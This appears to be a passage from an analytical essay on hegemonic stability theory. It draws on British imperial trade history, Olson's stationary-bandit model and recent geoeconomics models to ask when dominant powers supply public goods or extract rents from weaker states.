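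Eichengreen also uses a simple model to show why a dominant country may fail to keep others in a monetary system. Suppose each devaluation costs the world 30 in disruption, which countries bear in proportion to their size, and shifts 10 of output to the country that devalues. If two countries are equal, each would bear 15 to gain 10, so neither devalues. If one has only a fifth of the world economy, it bears 6 to gain 10, so it comes out 4 ahead by devaluing. The large country loses 34, made up of 24 in disruption and 10 in output. It could devalue in return to win back the 10, but that would cost it another 24, so it doesn't retaliate. It would do better to pay the small country between 4 and 34 to stay in. A hegemon in this model keeps to the rules and has reason to bribe others, but it can't credibly threaten them.

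The gold standard also benefited countries unequally. When the Bank of England raised interest rates, central banks in Paris, Berlin and other European cities raised theirs and drew money from poorer regions, which had no comparable way to draw it back. Crises that threatened a currency's link to gold therefore happened mainly outside Europe and North America. Eichengreen calls this the collective hegemony of Europe's centre over the periphery. Britain and its neighbours cooperated to keep their own currencies stable, and weaker countries absorbed part of the shock.

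### The Opium Wars and the treaty tariffs

The East India Company controlled opium production in Bengal and sold the drug to private merchants, who smuggled it into China. Opium sales helped pay for British purchases of Chinese tea. In 1839 Chinese officials seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests, and Britain went to war. The treaty of 1842 gave it Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars. A second war, which ended in 1860, opened more ports and brought another indemnity, and China legalized the opium trade.

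The treaties also fixed China's import duties at about 5 percent, so China could not protect its industries. Britain obtained similar terms elsewhere without a war. The Ottoman sultan agreed in 1838, when he needed foreign support against his rebellious governor in Egypt. Siam's king agreed in 1855, after watching Britain defeat both China and Burma. The table shows how long these limits lasted.

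| Country | Treaty | Usual import duty | Regained control of its tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire (later Turkey) | 1838 | 5%, including a 2% surcharge | 1929 |
| China | 1842–43 | About 5% | 1929–30 |
| Siam | 1855 | 3% | 1927 |
| Japan | 1858, revised 1866 | About 5% after 1866 | 1911 |

A low tariff does not by itself prove that Britain was extracting a rent. Chinese buyers got cheaper cloth, and a country too small to affect world prices gains nothing overall from taxing imports. But China lost revenue and the right to choose its own policy, and the indemnities simply transferred money from the loser to the winner.

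Foreigners also ran China's customs service from 1854, and British officials came to lead it. Dean notes that it collected revenue reliably, which was useful to the Chinese government too. British diplomats used their influence to win further privileges for traders, such as permission for steamers to tow salt barges on the Yangtze. British subjects in the treaty ports answered to British consuls instead of Chinese courts.

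Other western countries got much the same privileges under their own treaties. American and French merchants therefore benefited from wars that Britain had fought or led. Britain was providing them with something close to a public good, while China bore the burden.

### India

Britain governed India, so it did not need treaties there. Gallagher and Robinson point out that even while Britain advocated free trade, its government in India ran monopolies in opium and salt, adjusted tariffs to help British exporters and guaranteed the profits of British railway investors. The usual guarantee was a return of 5 percent a year. If a railway earned £3 on every £100 invested, Indian taxpayers owed the investors the other £2, so the investors had little reason to care whether their money was well spent.

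Tariff policy is the clearest example of Britain putting its own interests ahead of India's. The government of India abolished nearly all import duties in 1882. In 1894 it needed revenue again and brought back a 5 percent duty, which it soon extended to cotton goods. Lancashire's manufacturers protested, and in 1896 the government set the duty on imported cloth at 3.5 percent and taxed cloth from Indian mills at the same rate, so that the duty would not protect Indian mills. Britain imposed a similar tax on its own distillers to offset the duty on imported spirits, but that policy was chosen by Britain's own Parliament, while Indians had no vote on the cotton duties.

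India also made large annual payments to Britain, known as the home charges. They covered interest on government and railway debt, pensions for British officials, army costs and supplies. In 1901 they came to about £17 million. The India Office collected the money by selling bills in London. A British importer of jute could buy a bill with pounds, send it to Calcutta and exchange it for rupees to pay the supplier. The rupees came from the government's tax revenue in India, while the pounds stayed in London.

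These arrangements helped Britain keep buying American and European goods without losing gold. India sold more to Europe, America and China than it bought from them, and it owed Britain for cloth and the home charges. In *Studies in British Overseas Trade* (1960), the economic historian S. B. Saul estimated that Britain had a surplus of about £60 million with India in 1910, enough to cover more than two-fifths of its deficits with other countries. Indians received cloth and other goods for much of the £60 million, so only part of it was a transfer without return.

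Estimates of the transfer, which Indian nationalists called the drain, vary enormously. Dadabhai Naoroji, who made the idea famous, said in 1867 that nearly a quarter of the revenue raised in India went to England. The economist Angus Maddison, in *Class Structure and Economic Growth* (1971), put the drain at about 1.5 percent of Indian national income between 1921 and 1938, and probably a little more before that. In 2017 the economist Utsa Patnaik put the total for 1765 to 1938 at about $45 trillion in today's money.

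Maddison's and Patnaik's estimates of the drain from India differ mainly because they count different things. Maddison left out interest on railway debt, since India had received railways in return, and counted only a third of commercial profits. Patnaik treated India's whole export surplus as the drain and added 5 percent interest a year up to 2016. At that rate, £1 taken in 1800 becomes about £38,000 by 2016, so nearly all of Patnaik's $45 trillion total is interest.

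Maddison's approach is more useful for judging what British rule cost at the time. He reckoned that his 1.5 percent was about a quarter of what India could have saved and invested. India did get something for some of the payments. Research by Ferguson and Schularick, cited in Mitchener and Weidenmier's *Trade and Empire* (2008), found that colonies could borrow more cheaply because they belonged to the empire. But a fair price for a loan does not show that Indians would have chosen the loan, the railway or the army. Some of the spending, such as that on Indian troops in wars elsewhere, served British aims and is hard to call a service to India.

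### Informal empire and its critics

Gallagher and Robinson argued that mid-Victorian Britain, as well as the territory it ruled, had an informal empire of countries that it influenced and sometimes controlled. In their account, Britain wanted "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". Earlier historians had thought that Britain lost interest in empire in this period because free trade made colonies unnecessary. Gallagher and Robinson replied that these historians had looked only at the territory Britain formally ruled. The earlier view did not fit the facts even there, since Britain took New Zealand, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong, among other places, between 1841 and 1851.

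After the British navy carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil to escape Napoleon, Britain's representative there obtained a treaty in 1810 that set lower duties on British goods than on Portuguese ones. Britain seldom needed such direct pressure in Argentina and Brazil later, because landowners and merchants who lived off exports also wanted stable government and foreign capital, and pursued both in local politics.

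Critics objected both to the evidence and to the word "empire". D. C. M. Platt argued in *The Imperialism of Free Trade: Some Reservations* (1968) that mid-Victorian governments did not think it was their job to promote trade so actively. Attard recounts later disputes in *Informal Empire* (2022). Andrew Thompson called Britain's informal empire in Argentina essentially a myth, but later allowed that the idea was still worth debating. Martin Lynn, who studied West Africa, doubted that informal influence amounted to imperialism in any real sense.

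Dean tested the idea of informal empire on China. He required evidence that Britain had used more than market pressure, that China had been subordinated to its own disadvantage, and that British subjects had gained economically. The political evidence was strong, but the trade fell short of the merchants' high hopes, and Dean concluded that the claims for informal empire were extravagant. His last requirement is a reasonable test of whether the policy succeeded but a poor test of whether it hurt China, because a country can lose from coercion even when the other side gains little.

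China was not part of an empire by Doyle's definition, because Britain did not control its policy as a whole, but the Chinese government lost control of its tariff and much of its authority over foreigners. For judging whether hegemony was benevolent, those losses matter more than whether China fits the definition.

### Did more trade make colonies better off?

Defenders of the empire can point out that it increased trade. Mitchener and Weidenmier collected more than 21,000 observations of trade between 880 pairs of countries and colonies from 1870 to 1913. Using a gravity model, as Accominotti and Flandreau did for the trade treaties, they found that two places in the same empire traded roughly twice as much as similar pairs that were not, though estimates of the increase ranged from 54 to 486 percent depending on the method. Empires may have conquered places that already traded heavily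 with them, so they also predicted each empire's growth from the earlier expansion of its rivals, and still found a large effect. They attribute the effect to common languages, shared currencies and, in some empires, favourable tariffs, though Britain generally charged the same duties on goods from inside and outside its empire.

They do not say whether colonies were better off, and they acknowledge that some of the trade may have depended on coercion. Suppose a colony exports goods worth £80 a year and imports goods worth £80. Its rulers then tax it £20 a year to pay pensions abroad, so it has to export another £20 of goods. Its total trade rises from £160 to £180, but its people have £20 less to consume. Trade figures alone do not show whether such a rise came from coercion or from voluntary exchange that benefits both sides.

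Some colonial subjects surely gained. Cocoa exports from the Gold Coast boomed before 1914, and African farmers grew most of the crop on their own account. To judge whether a colony gained overall, we would need to know what its people earned, what they paid in taxes, and how they would have traded if they had governed themselves.

### Who could refuse British terms?

Much depended on a society's outside option, its best alternative to accepting Britain's terms. The United States protected its industries, although Britain would have preferred it to remain a supplier of cotton and food. Russia also refused free trade. Gallagher and Robinson write that Britain could not force Russia to accept it, so it encouraged grain production in the Ottoman Empire, where British pressure worked. They thought Britain applied such pressure only where local conditions did not suit its trade or strategy and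 the society's "relative weakness" allowed it.

Japan gained better treatment as it grew more powerful. It accepted a tariff set by treaty in 1858, then built a modern army and navy and defeated Russia in 1905. It regained full control of its tariff in 1911, well before China, Siam or Turkey.

However, Britain did not always extract rents from the weak. Canada and the Australian colony of Victoria could not have fought Britain, yet it let them tax British manufactures while denying India the same freedom. Britain had lost thirteen American colonies in a dispute over taxation, and it was more willing to trust settlers of European descent with self-government. By about 1870 China was weak enough for Britain to demand more, but the Foreign Office propped up the Chinese government, partly because disorder would have hurt trade.

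Britain's suppression of the slave trade fits the pattern only in part. Britain bullied Brazil and gave way to the United States, as one would expect, but it damaged its own trade with Brazil in the process. Africans who escaped enslavement gained the most, and they had no power over Britain.

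## Does dominance go with openness and stability in the data?

Britain's history alone can't show whether dominance leads to open trade, because so much else changed in the same century. Scholars have therefore compared different periods and, more recently, large numbers of countries. The best-known early comparison, Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), covers 1820 to the early 1970s.

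Krasner assumed that states want national income, economic growth, social stability and political power. Open trade raises a large, advanced state's income, and also its growth while it is pulling ahead. It also adds to the state's political power, because the state can threaten to stop trading, which would hurt its partners more than itself. Foreign competition makes its society less stable, but less so than in other countries because trade is a small part of its economy. Krasner therefore expected trade to be most open while a hegemon was rising. He also thought a world of many small, advanced states could well be open, while a few large states at different levels of development would probably keep their markets closed.

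### Krasner's six periods

Krasner measured power by comparing the leading state with its nearest rival in income per person, total output, and shares of world trade and foreign investment. He counted trade as becoming more open when tariffs fell, when trade grew faster than national income, and when rich countries traded less exclusively with poorer regions tied to them, such as West Africa in France's case. The last column of the table shows his own verdict.

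| Period | World trade | Leading state | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–79 | Opening | Britain, rising | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Closing slightly | Britain, starting to decline | Yes |
| 1900–13 | Opening | Britain, declining | Not fully |
| 1919–39 | Closing | United States, already the largest economy | Not fully |
| 1945–60 | Opening | United States, at its peak | Yes |
| 1960 to early 1970s | Opening | United States, declining | Not fully |

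Krasner thought the evidence confirmed his argument fairly well. The argument fits three of the six periods, which is not much better than guessing, though those three cover about twice as many years as the others.

One of the three is also doubtful. Krasner put the peak of British power at around 1880, but Germany raised its tariffs in 1879, so the closure began when Britain was at its strongest. In 1880 Britain's share of world trade was 2.2 times that of the next country, and the ratio had hardly changed ten years later. Krasner himself wrote that cheap grain from the American Midwest set off the new tariffs.

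The interwar years pose a different problem for the theory. In 1928 the American economy was more than three times the size of the next largest, but its share of world trade was only 26 percent above Britain's. Krasner did not settle whether the United States was strong enough to create an open system, but he was sure it had hardly tried.

### Does a time lag rescue the theory?

Krasner explained the cases that didn't fit by arguing that policy lags behind changes in power. Governments seldom rethink their trade policy until a crisis forces them to, and by then the policy has strengthened the groups that profit from it. Free trade enriched British exporters and the City of London and weakened the farmers who would have wanted protection. International banking houses dominated the Bank of England's governing body, so monetary policy served foreign business even when domestic industry needed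 help. In the United States, a century of tariffs had built up industries that relied on them and had easy access to the congressional committees that set the rates.

This is a good explanation of why trade policy changes slowly, but it makes the theory much harder to refute. Britain kept its market open for about fifty years after its peak. The United States began to lower its tariffs in 1934, about fifteen years after it became the strongest economy by all of Krasner's measures. If the delay can be any length, an open market under a declining hegemon and a closed market under a rising one can both be explained as delays. Webb and Krasner conceded in 1989 that nobody had yet analysed these delays systematically.

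The amendment does make one testable prediction. If policy comes into line with power only after a crisis, a declining hegemon should turn to protection when a serious crisis comes. The United States went through a second oil shock in 1979, then a deep recession and the Third World debt crisis in the early 1980s. It added some import restrictions, but it also took part in a new round of tariff cuts and kept its market largely open. Either the amendment was wrong about these crises, or the United States was not really declining.

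### Was the United States declining?

Webb and Krasner found that American power had fallen sharply and then stopped falling. The American share of OECD countries' combined output dropped from 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, and was still 40 percent in 1986. The American economy was 3.2 times the size of the Soviet economy in 1951, 1.8 times in 1970 and 1.9 times in 1984. Writers in the mid-1970s had assumed the decline would continue.

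The world economy also became more open in most respects. American trade grew from 9.5 percent of national output in 1960 to 21.7 percent in 1987. Net international bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. Trade policy is harder to judge because governments cut tariffs but made more use of quotas and other nontariff barriers. These covered 20 percent of the manufactured goods that OECD countries consumed in 1980 and 30 percent in 1983. Webb and Krasner had no comparable figures for the 1950s, so they couldn't tell whether total protection had risen or fallen.

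Whether this counts against the theory depends on when American hegemony ended, and the theory's supporters never agreed on a date. Krasner thought serious decline had begun as early as 1960, Kindleberger put the end of hegemony between 1963 and 1971, and Gilpin thought the decline began after the mid-1960s. Russett doubted that there had been much decline at all, and *Hegemony, Hierarchy, and Unipolarity*, a later survey of the field, calls the belief in American decline incorrect. If Russett and the survey are right, trade stayed open under a hegemon, as the theory predicts, but then the 1970s and 1980s provide no evidence about what happens when a hegemon is gone.

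### Two theories under one name

Webb and Krasner also separated two versions of the theory that scholars had tended to mix. In Kindleberger's collective-goods version, every country gains from an open and stable economy, and the hegemon solves the free-rider problem. In the security version, which Gilpin and Krasner emphasized, states also care about who gains more, because a rival can turn its gains into military strength.

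American policy in the Cold War helps distinguish the collective-goods version of the theory from the security version. The United States restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, even though its exporters lost business to European and Japanese firms that faced looser rules. It traded fairly freely with its allies, although they were growing faster than it was until the 1970s. The security version can explain this difference in treatment, for much the same reason that Gowa gave, but the collective-goods version cannot.

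Webb and Krasner concluded that the alliance against the Soviet Union was an important reason western economies stayed open to one another. They are convincing about which countries the United States let in, but they could not know what would happen without a Soviet threat. After 1991 trade among the allies stayed open and spread into eastern Europe, which we would not expect if a common enemy had been keeping it open. But the United States also became more dominant than ever in the 1990s, so a supporter of hegemonic stability theory could credit American dominance instead.

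In an article subtitled "Naked Emperor or Tattered Monarch with Potential?", David Lake (1993) similarly split the theory into two research programmes. Leadership theory is about who supplies the public goods that keep the world economy stable. Hegemony theory is about why countries prefer open or closed trade, and how a dominant state affects that choice.

Testing the two programmes Lake distinguishes requires different evidence. Tariffs and trade volumes bear on hegemony theory, but they reveal little about whether anyone will lend during a bank run. Webb and Krasner made the same point when they wrote that Kindleberger's argument might not yet have been truly tested. In the early 1980s the United States kept its market open and lent to indebted countries, as Kindleberger thought a stabilizer should. This gives his argument some support, but it can't show whether several countries could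 have done the same job together.

### Concentration of power, trade and war

Krasner sorted history into a few periods, which left a lot to his judgment. Mansfield used a continuous measure of how unevenly the major powers shared military, industrial and demographic resources, first in *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade* (1992) and again in his book *Power, Trade, and War* (1994). He found a U-shaped relationship, with trade highest relative to world output when power was either highly concentrated or widely spread, and lowest in between.

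This fits Krasner's full argument better than the simple claim that openness needs a hegemon, because Krasner also expected many small states to trade freely. It also fits the optimal-tariff argument, because several fairly large states would each be tempted to tax imports. *Regional Power and Trade* (2015) lists Mansfield among the scholars who also found Krasner's link between hegemony and trade when using other definitions.

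In *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, Mansfield (1992) found roughly the reverse pattern for war, which was most frequent when power was moderately concentrated. He also found that the number of major powers and the inequality among them both affected war, and that the effect of each depended on the other. If war does peak at moderate concentration, a dominant state's decline may first make war more likely, even if a world of evenly matched states would eventually be fairly peaceful. But trade and peace do not always move together. Trade grew quickly from 1900 to 1913, and a world war began the next year.

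### Two centuries of treaties

*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far. It starts from the idea that countries prefer different policies but trade more easily when their policies are alike. A hegemon's market is so valuable that other countries move towards its policies, which also makes their policies more alike. Trade can then grow even among the other countries.

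To measure how closely countries' policies match, they collected 76,849 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020, on subjects from trade and taxation to extradition. They measured power with an index that combines military, economic, technological, demographic and diplomatic strength. They tested whether powerful countries sign more treaties, and whether countries with more treaties between them trade more.

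Powerful countries sign more treaties. After allowing for population, exports and lasting characteristics, a country's share of new treaties is 5.3 percentage points higher when it has more than 10 percent of world power. If only Britain up to the 1910s and the United States from the 1940s count as hegemons, the difference is 7.6 points. These differences are substantial because even the largest powers usually sign only 10 to 25 percent of the world's treaties in a decade.

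Broner and colleagues relate treaties to trade using a gravity model with about 1.2 million observations. Pairs of countries with twice as many recent treaties trade about 19 percent more. Much of this difference reflects lasting ties between particular countries, such as a shared history. When they compare each pair with itself over time, doubling the number of treaties goes with about 7 percent more trade.

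Countries may also sign treaties because they already trade a lot. To test this, Broner and colleagues checked whether current trade was related to treaties signed over the next ten years. They found no significant link, whereas treaties from the previous twenty years did predict trade. They also found that two countries closely aligned with the United States trade about 5 percent more with each other than expected from their own treaties. They still warn that the results don't prove cause and effect, because governments can sign treaties when they expect trade to grow anyway.

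These results support several steps in the argument but not all of it. A hegemon can sign a larger share of the world's treaties without the total number rising. The gravity model compares a country's trade with different partners, so it can't show whether a hegemon raises world trade or mainly redirects it towards its friends.

The totals support the theory less than these comparisons do. The number of new treaties fell sharply after 2001. Broner and colleagues link this to the rise of China, but the fall began when the United States was still far ahead of every other country. Governments may also have signed fewer treaties because they already had so many.

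### Two hegemons and many other causes

The main weakness of this research is that it has only two widely accepted hegemons, and adding more countries and years does not change that. Broner and colleagues have 1,496 observations of countries in different decades, but only Britain and the United States qualify when they identify hegemons from historical accounts. Their power index adds cases by letting several countries qualify at once, but it then measures what great powers do rather than what happens when one state dominates.

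The world has clearly lost a hegemon only once, around the First World War. The war also left debts, new borders and unstable currencies, and any of these could have reduced trade in the 1920s and 1930s.

Cheaper transport is the main rival explanation for the growth of trade under Britain. Suppose American grain costs 80 to grow and 60 to ship to Hamburg, where local grain sells for 120. Nobody will import it at 140. If railways and steamships cut the cost of shipping to 30, the grain arrives at 110 and undersells German farmers. Trade grows wherever governments let the grain in, and elsewhere farmers demand a tariff of more than 10 to keep it out. Both the growth of trade and the tariffs of 1879 could therefore have come from cheaper transport, without any change in British power.

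Openness can also increase while stability declines. After 1970 trade and lending across borders kept growing, but exchange rates and oil prices became less stable, growth slowed, and inflation and unemployment rose. Webb and Krasner linked some of these problems to American decline. In 1967 the United States had enough spare oil production to make up for an Arab embargo, but by 1973 it did not. A researcher who measured only trade would count the 1970s as a success for the world economy, despite the inflation and unstable exchange rates.

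### Which version survives?

The data contradict the strict claim that the world economy is open whenever, and only when, there is a hegemon. Trade grew before 1914 while Britain was declining, and it shrank between the wars although the United States was the largest economy. McKeown's work on European tariffs and Eichengreen's on monetary systems also provide evidence against the claim.

The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that a dominant state that wants open trade makes it more likely, mostly among countries friendly to that state. This is close to the security version, and the finding that America's partners trade more with one another supports it. But the effect depends on what the dominant state wants, which measures of its power don't capture. Kindleberger's claim about crises may also be right, but there have been too few crises to test it statistically.

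None of these tests shows whether weaker states were treated well. In Broner and colleagues' model, countries whose preferred policies differ most from the hegemon's can lose from globalization. A hegemon of middling size may threaten to stop trading with them, which a very large one has no need to do, and trade that depends on such threats can leave the world as a whole worse off. Krasner wrote that Britain forced India into the world economy, and counted this among the ways it made trade more open. Counting treaties has the same problem, because the agreements that fixed China's and Siam's tariffs would count as closer alignment with Britain.

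## What makes a leading power provide or extract?

How a dominant state treats weaker ones depends largely on what it gains from providing public goods and from demanding payment. Mancur Olson worked out the basic argument about rulers and their subjects, and other scholars have applied it to hegemons.

### A ruler with a stake in output

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily but also used his army against roaming bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them every year and the bandits soon moved on.

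A roving bandit takes everything he can, since the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit, who controls a territory and means to stay, collects more over time if he takes only part of what people produce, so that they still have a reason to work. He also keeps other thieves out, and he will pay for roads or irrigation if they bring in more tax than they cost. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published in 1996) puts this argument into mathematical form.

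Olson called a ruler's stake in other people's prosperity an encompassing interest, measured by the share of their gains that the ruler captures. A ruler who captures a third of any extra income will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar raises national income by only three dollars, because he then gets just that one dollar back.

A simplified model shows how much the share matters. Let G be the amount of the public good and let output be 20 times the square root of G. Each unit of G costs c, and the leading power captures a share s of output. It does best for itself by supplying:

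G = (10s / c)²

The table shows the results when each unit costs 1.

| Share the power captures | Public good supplied | Output | Left for the power after costs | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 180 | 81 | 18 |

The group as a whole does best with 100 units, which would raise output to 200 and leave 100 after costs. A power that captures half of output stops at 25 units because one more would cost it 1 but add slightly less than 2 to output, and so less than 1 to its own income. If the cost of each unit doubles, the same power supplies only about 6.

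The larger the leading power's share, the more of the public good it supplies, but everyone else is best off when it takes half. They end up with 18 if it takes a tenth, because it supplies so little, and also with 18 if it takes nine-tenths, because it keeps nearly everything.

The model leaves out the effect of taxes on work and investment. In Olson's account, a ruler raises taxes until any further increase would reduce production so much that revenue fell. That rate is far higher than he needs to pay for public goods, and he spends the rest on himself, often on armies and conquest. Olson nevertheless disliked the phrase "predatory state". He thought such a ruler was more like a rancher than a wolf, since a rancher protects and waters his cattle, though for his own benefit.

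Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions the assumption that rulers behave like profit-maximizing businesses, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both held power for decades, yet their policies led to famines and killed millions of people whose work they could have taxed. An encompassing interest gives a ruler a reason to care about output, but ideology or fear of rivals can matter more to him.

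### From rulers to hegemons

Hamada (1995), in *A Simple Analytic of a Selfish Hegemon*, compares a hegemon to the lord of a manor. The lord owns so much of the land that he pays for irrigation himself, and the small farmers exploit him by using this public good for free. But when he trades private goods with the farmers, he can exploit them by using his monopoly power to get better prices.

Hamada also models two countries that share a public good. Ideally, everyone would spend a third of their income on it, but the smaller country contributes nothing if it has two-fifths of the world's population or less. At exactly two-fifths, total supply is only three-fifths of the ideal.

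The analogy between a ruler and a hegemon is weak in several ways. A hegemon cannot tax other countries as a ruler taxes subjects, so it captures much less of their income. If a hegemon produces a quarter of world output and captures 5 percent of the rest through trade, investment and the use of its currency, its total share is about 0.29. In the model, a hegemon with that share supplies about 8 units of the public good.

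Most of that share comes from its own economy, so damage to other economies costs it little. A ruler who takes a third of national income stops raising taxes when the last dollar he collects costs the country three dollars. A hegemon that captures only 5 percent of foreign output could profitably keep extracting until the last dollar it took cost foreigners 20 dollars, if they had no way to refuse.

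Olson also compared rulers with anarchy, which is a very low standard. If Snidal is right that a few large states can often cooperate without a hegemon, the hegemon deserves credit only for what it adds to that cooperation.

Finally, Gowa pointed out that a hegemon has reason to fear an adversary's growth. Rulers sometimes face a similar problem at home. South Korea's military governments promoted rapid growth, and by the late 1980s a much richer and better educated population had forced them to accept democracy.

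### How long the leader expects to last

An encompassing interest in future output matters to a ruler only if he expects to be around to tax it. Olson argues that an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, refusing to repay his debts, and printing money, which in effect makes him a roving bandit again. Olson thought this helped explain why subjects wished their kings a long life and accepted hereditary succession, even though the king's son is almost never the most talented candidate.

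A hegemon whose currency other countries use faces a similar temptation. For example, foreigners' trust might save it 20 a year in borrowing costs, but it could gain 100 at once by letting inflation wipe out part of what it owes them. Ignoring interest, the inflation leaves it better off if it expects to lose its position within five years. If it expects to lead for thirty years, it would give up 600 to gain 100.

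But even a patient autocrat has trouble winning people's trust. Nobody can enforce his promises, because he can overrule any judge. His subjects also know that illness or the threat of a coup could make him short-sighted, so they invest less even while he behaves well. Elected leaders may have even shorter terms, but in a secure democracy the courts enforce contracts whoever is in office. Foreign governments can rely on those courts much less. A foreign bondholder may be able to sue in the hegemon's courts, but a government that objects to a new tariff usually has to negotiate.

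A long horizon can also make a hegemon less careful. In the model by Carvalho and colleagues, a leader that never expects to be replaced loses its motive for preserving rules. Such a hegemon should still treat countries well if it profits from their growth, but this does little to protect countries too poor to matter to it.

### How much can a hegemon charge?

Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how trade can give one state power over another. If a state can interrupt trade with little harm to itself but great harm to its partner, the partner has reason to do what that state wants. Hirschman called this the influence effect. Eichengreen writes that the book attracted almost no attention when it was published but has become central to geoeconomics, the study of how states use economic ties to gain power.

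Nazi Germany's trade with central and eastern Europe was Hirschman's main example. By 1938 Germany bought nearly 60 percent of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria took about 1 percent of Germany's. Germany paid more than world prices for many of the region's goods, which gave its suppliers even more to lose. Hirschman thought ordinary trade between a large country and a small one could have the same effect without the high prices.

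A second formula gives the limit on what a hegemon can demand:

maximum charge = value of access − value of the outside option

If access to the hegemon's market is worth 100 to a country and its best alternative is worth 70, the hegemon can demand up to 30 in return. It might ask for money, votes at the United Nations or a military base, but the country will refuse any combination whose total burden on it exceeds 30.

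Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, used this kind of reasoning against Hirschman. If the hegemon already charges 30, the country has nothing more to lose and will not also change its vote. The hegemon has to buy the vote by charging less. If changing its vote costs the country 5 and is worth 12 to the hegemon, the hegemon can cut its charge to 25 and come out 7 ahead. If the change is worth only 3 to the hegemon, it does better to keep charging 30. Wagner concluded that unequal dependence does not by itself produce political influence, because a deal has to leave both sides better off than bargaining over money alone would.

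Wagner's further claim that a state already charging its optimal tariff has no trade leverage left seems too strong. In the earlier tariff example, exporters still sold 80 tonnes at a price of 80, although they could have supplied the first tonne for about 60. They still gained about 800 from the trade, and the importing state could threaten to end that gain by refusing to buy anything.

Hirschman's argument is most plausible when the hegemon has not yet used its market power. Private importers and banks compete with one another, so they rarely charge foreigners the most that foreigners would pay. This leaves foreigners with gains that the hegemon's government can threaten to take away. But Hirschman wrote in 1978 that his book had overstated the importance of the influence effect.

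### Threats that make agreements possible

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have turned Hirschman's idea into formal models. Their paper *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) defines a hegemon as a country that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships. If another state breaks one agreement, the hegemon can punish it in all of them.

This can benefit both sides. For example, a poor country's government may want to borrow 50 that no court can make it repay. If the only penalty for default is losing access to future loans worth 30, it will default, so nobody lends to it. But if the lender's government could also cut off trade worth 40, default would cost 70, more than the loan, and lending becomes possible. Clayton and colleagues partly explain China's Belt and Road Initiative, an official lending programme, in this way.

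The lender can then demand political concessions in return for making the loan possible. If the loan would leave the borrower 15 better off, the concessions can take away up to the full 15. In this model, the hegemon adds value to the world economy by enforcing agreements that would otherwise fail, but it destroys some value by changing what others buy and produce to suit itself. Which effect is larger depends on how badly agreements would work without the hegemon.

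### Why targets reduce their dependence

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, study how countries defend themselves against a hegemon. If access is worth 100 to a country and its alternative is worth 70, the hegemon can charge at most 30. The hegemon can raise that maximum to 40 either by making access worth 110 or by reducing the alternative to 60. If it then charges the full 40, the country keeps 70 in the first case and 60 in the second. In both cases the country is left with the value of its alternative, so it wants to make that alternative better.

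Payment systems are their main example. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join it, so one global system is efficient. But alternative systems then become poor substitutes because hardly anyone uses them. The hegemon exploits this by pressing foreign banks to use its system even more, and their own less, than would be best for the world.

A country can respond by restricting the hegemon's system and supporting its own. In the earlier example, greater use might raise the value of its own system from 70 to 80. The hegemon's system is still worth more, at 100, but the country would have kept only 70 of that. The table compares the results.

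| What happens | Country keeps | Hegemon gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemon charges all it can | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Country relies on its own system | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Hegemon limits its charge to 15 | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The first outcome won't last if countries can foresee it, because they will build their own systems and the hegemon will get nothing. The hegemon does better if it can promise to charge no more than 15, which gives countries a reason to stay. Any limit below 20 would work in this example. But the promise has to be believable, because once a country depends on the hegemon's system, the hegemon will be tempted to charge 30.

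Clayton and colleagues interpret the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization as promises of this kind. In their view, the hegemon used its power through the liberal order, even though that order limited what it could do. Their model shows that a purely selfish hegemon could want such institutions, but it is not evidence that the United States created them out of self-interest.

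One country's defences can also harm others, because when some countries leave the global system, it becomes less useful to those that remain, and more of them leave. In the basic model this continues until every country relies entirely on its own system. Everyone would then be better off if there were no hegemon and countries could use the global system without fear. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and their more general model predicts only a tendency in the same direction. The basic model also assumes that the hegemon takes the whole gain from access unless it has promised not to.

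Countries may not need to go nearly that far to protect themselves, because a hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of an input. The calculation below shows how much a country's cost for the input rises if the hegemon stops supplying it. It uses a standard formula for imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 5.

| Hegemon's share of the input | Rise in cost after a cutoff |
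|---|---|
| 95% | 111% |
| 85% | 61% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 40% | 14% |

If the hegemon's share falls from 95 to 85 percent, the threat loses almost half its force, whereas a fall from 50 to 40 percent makes little difference. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services that other countries use. Small alternatives could therefore reduce American financial power substantially without breaking up the system. Chinese power comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

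### Does it help if the hegemon can withhold the good?

Weaker states can be better off when a hegemon can cut off access to a good, even though they pay more for it, because the ability to charge gives the hegemon a reason to supply more. In the earlier model, a hegemon that captures only a tenth of output supplies one unit of the good, and everyone else keeps 18 units of output. If it can withhold the good and uses that power to capture half of output, it supplies 25 units, and everyone else keeps 50.

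That holds only up to a point. If the power keeps raising its share, others eventually lose more from the higher charge than they gain from the larger supply. Their outside option then limits how much it can take. If they could earn 40 without the power, they would refuse to let it take more than about 72 percent of output. If they had no alternative, nothing in the model would stop it from taking nearly everything.

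Some goods also become easier to withhold over time. A new payment system has to attract users, so its owner has good reason to be generous. Once everyone depends on it, the owner can exclude a country with little harm to itself. A hegemon's early generosity is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later.

### Rivals and allies

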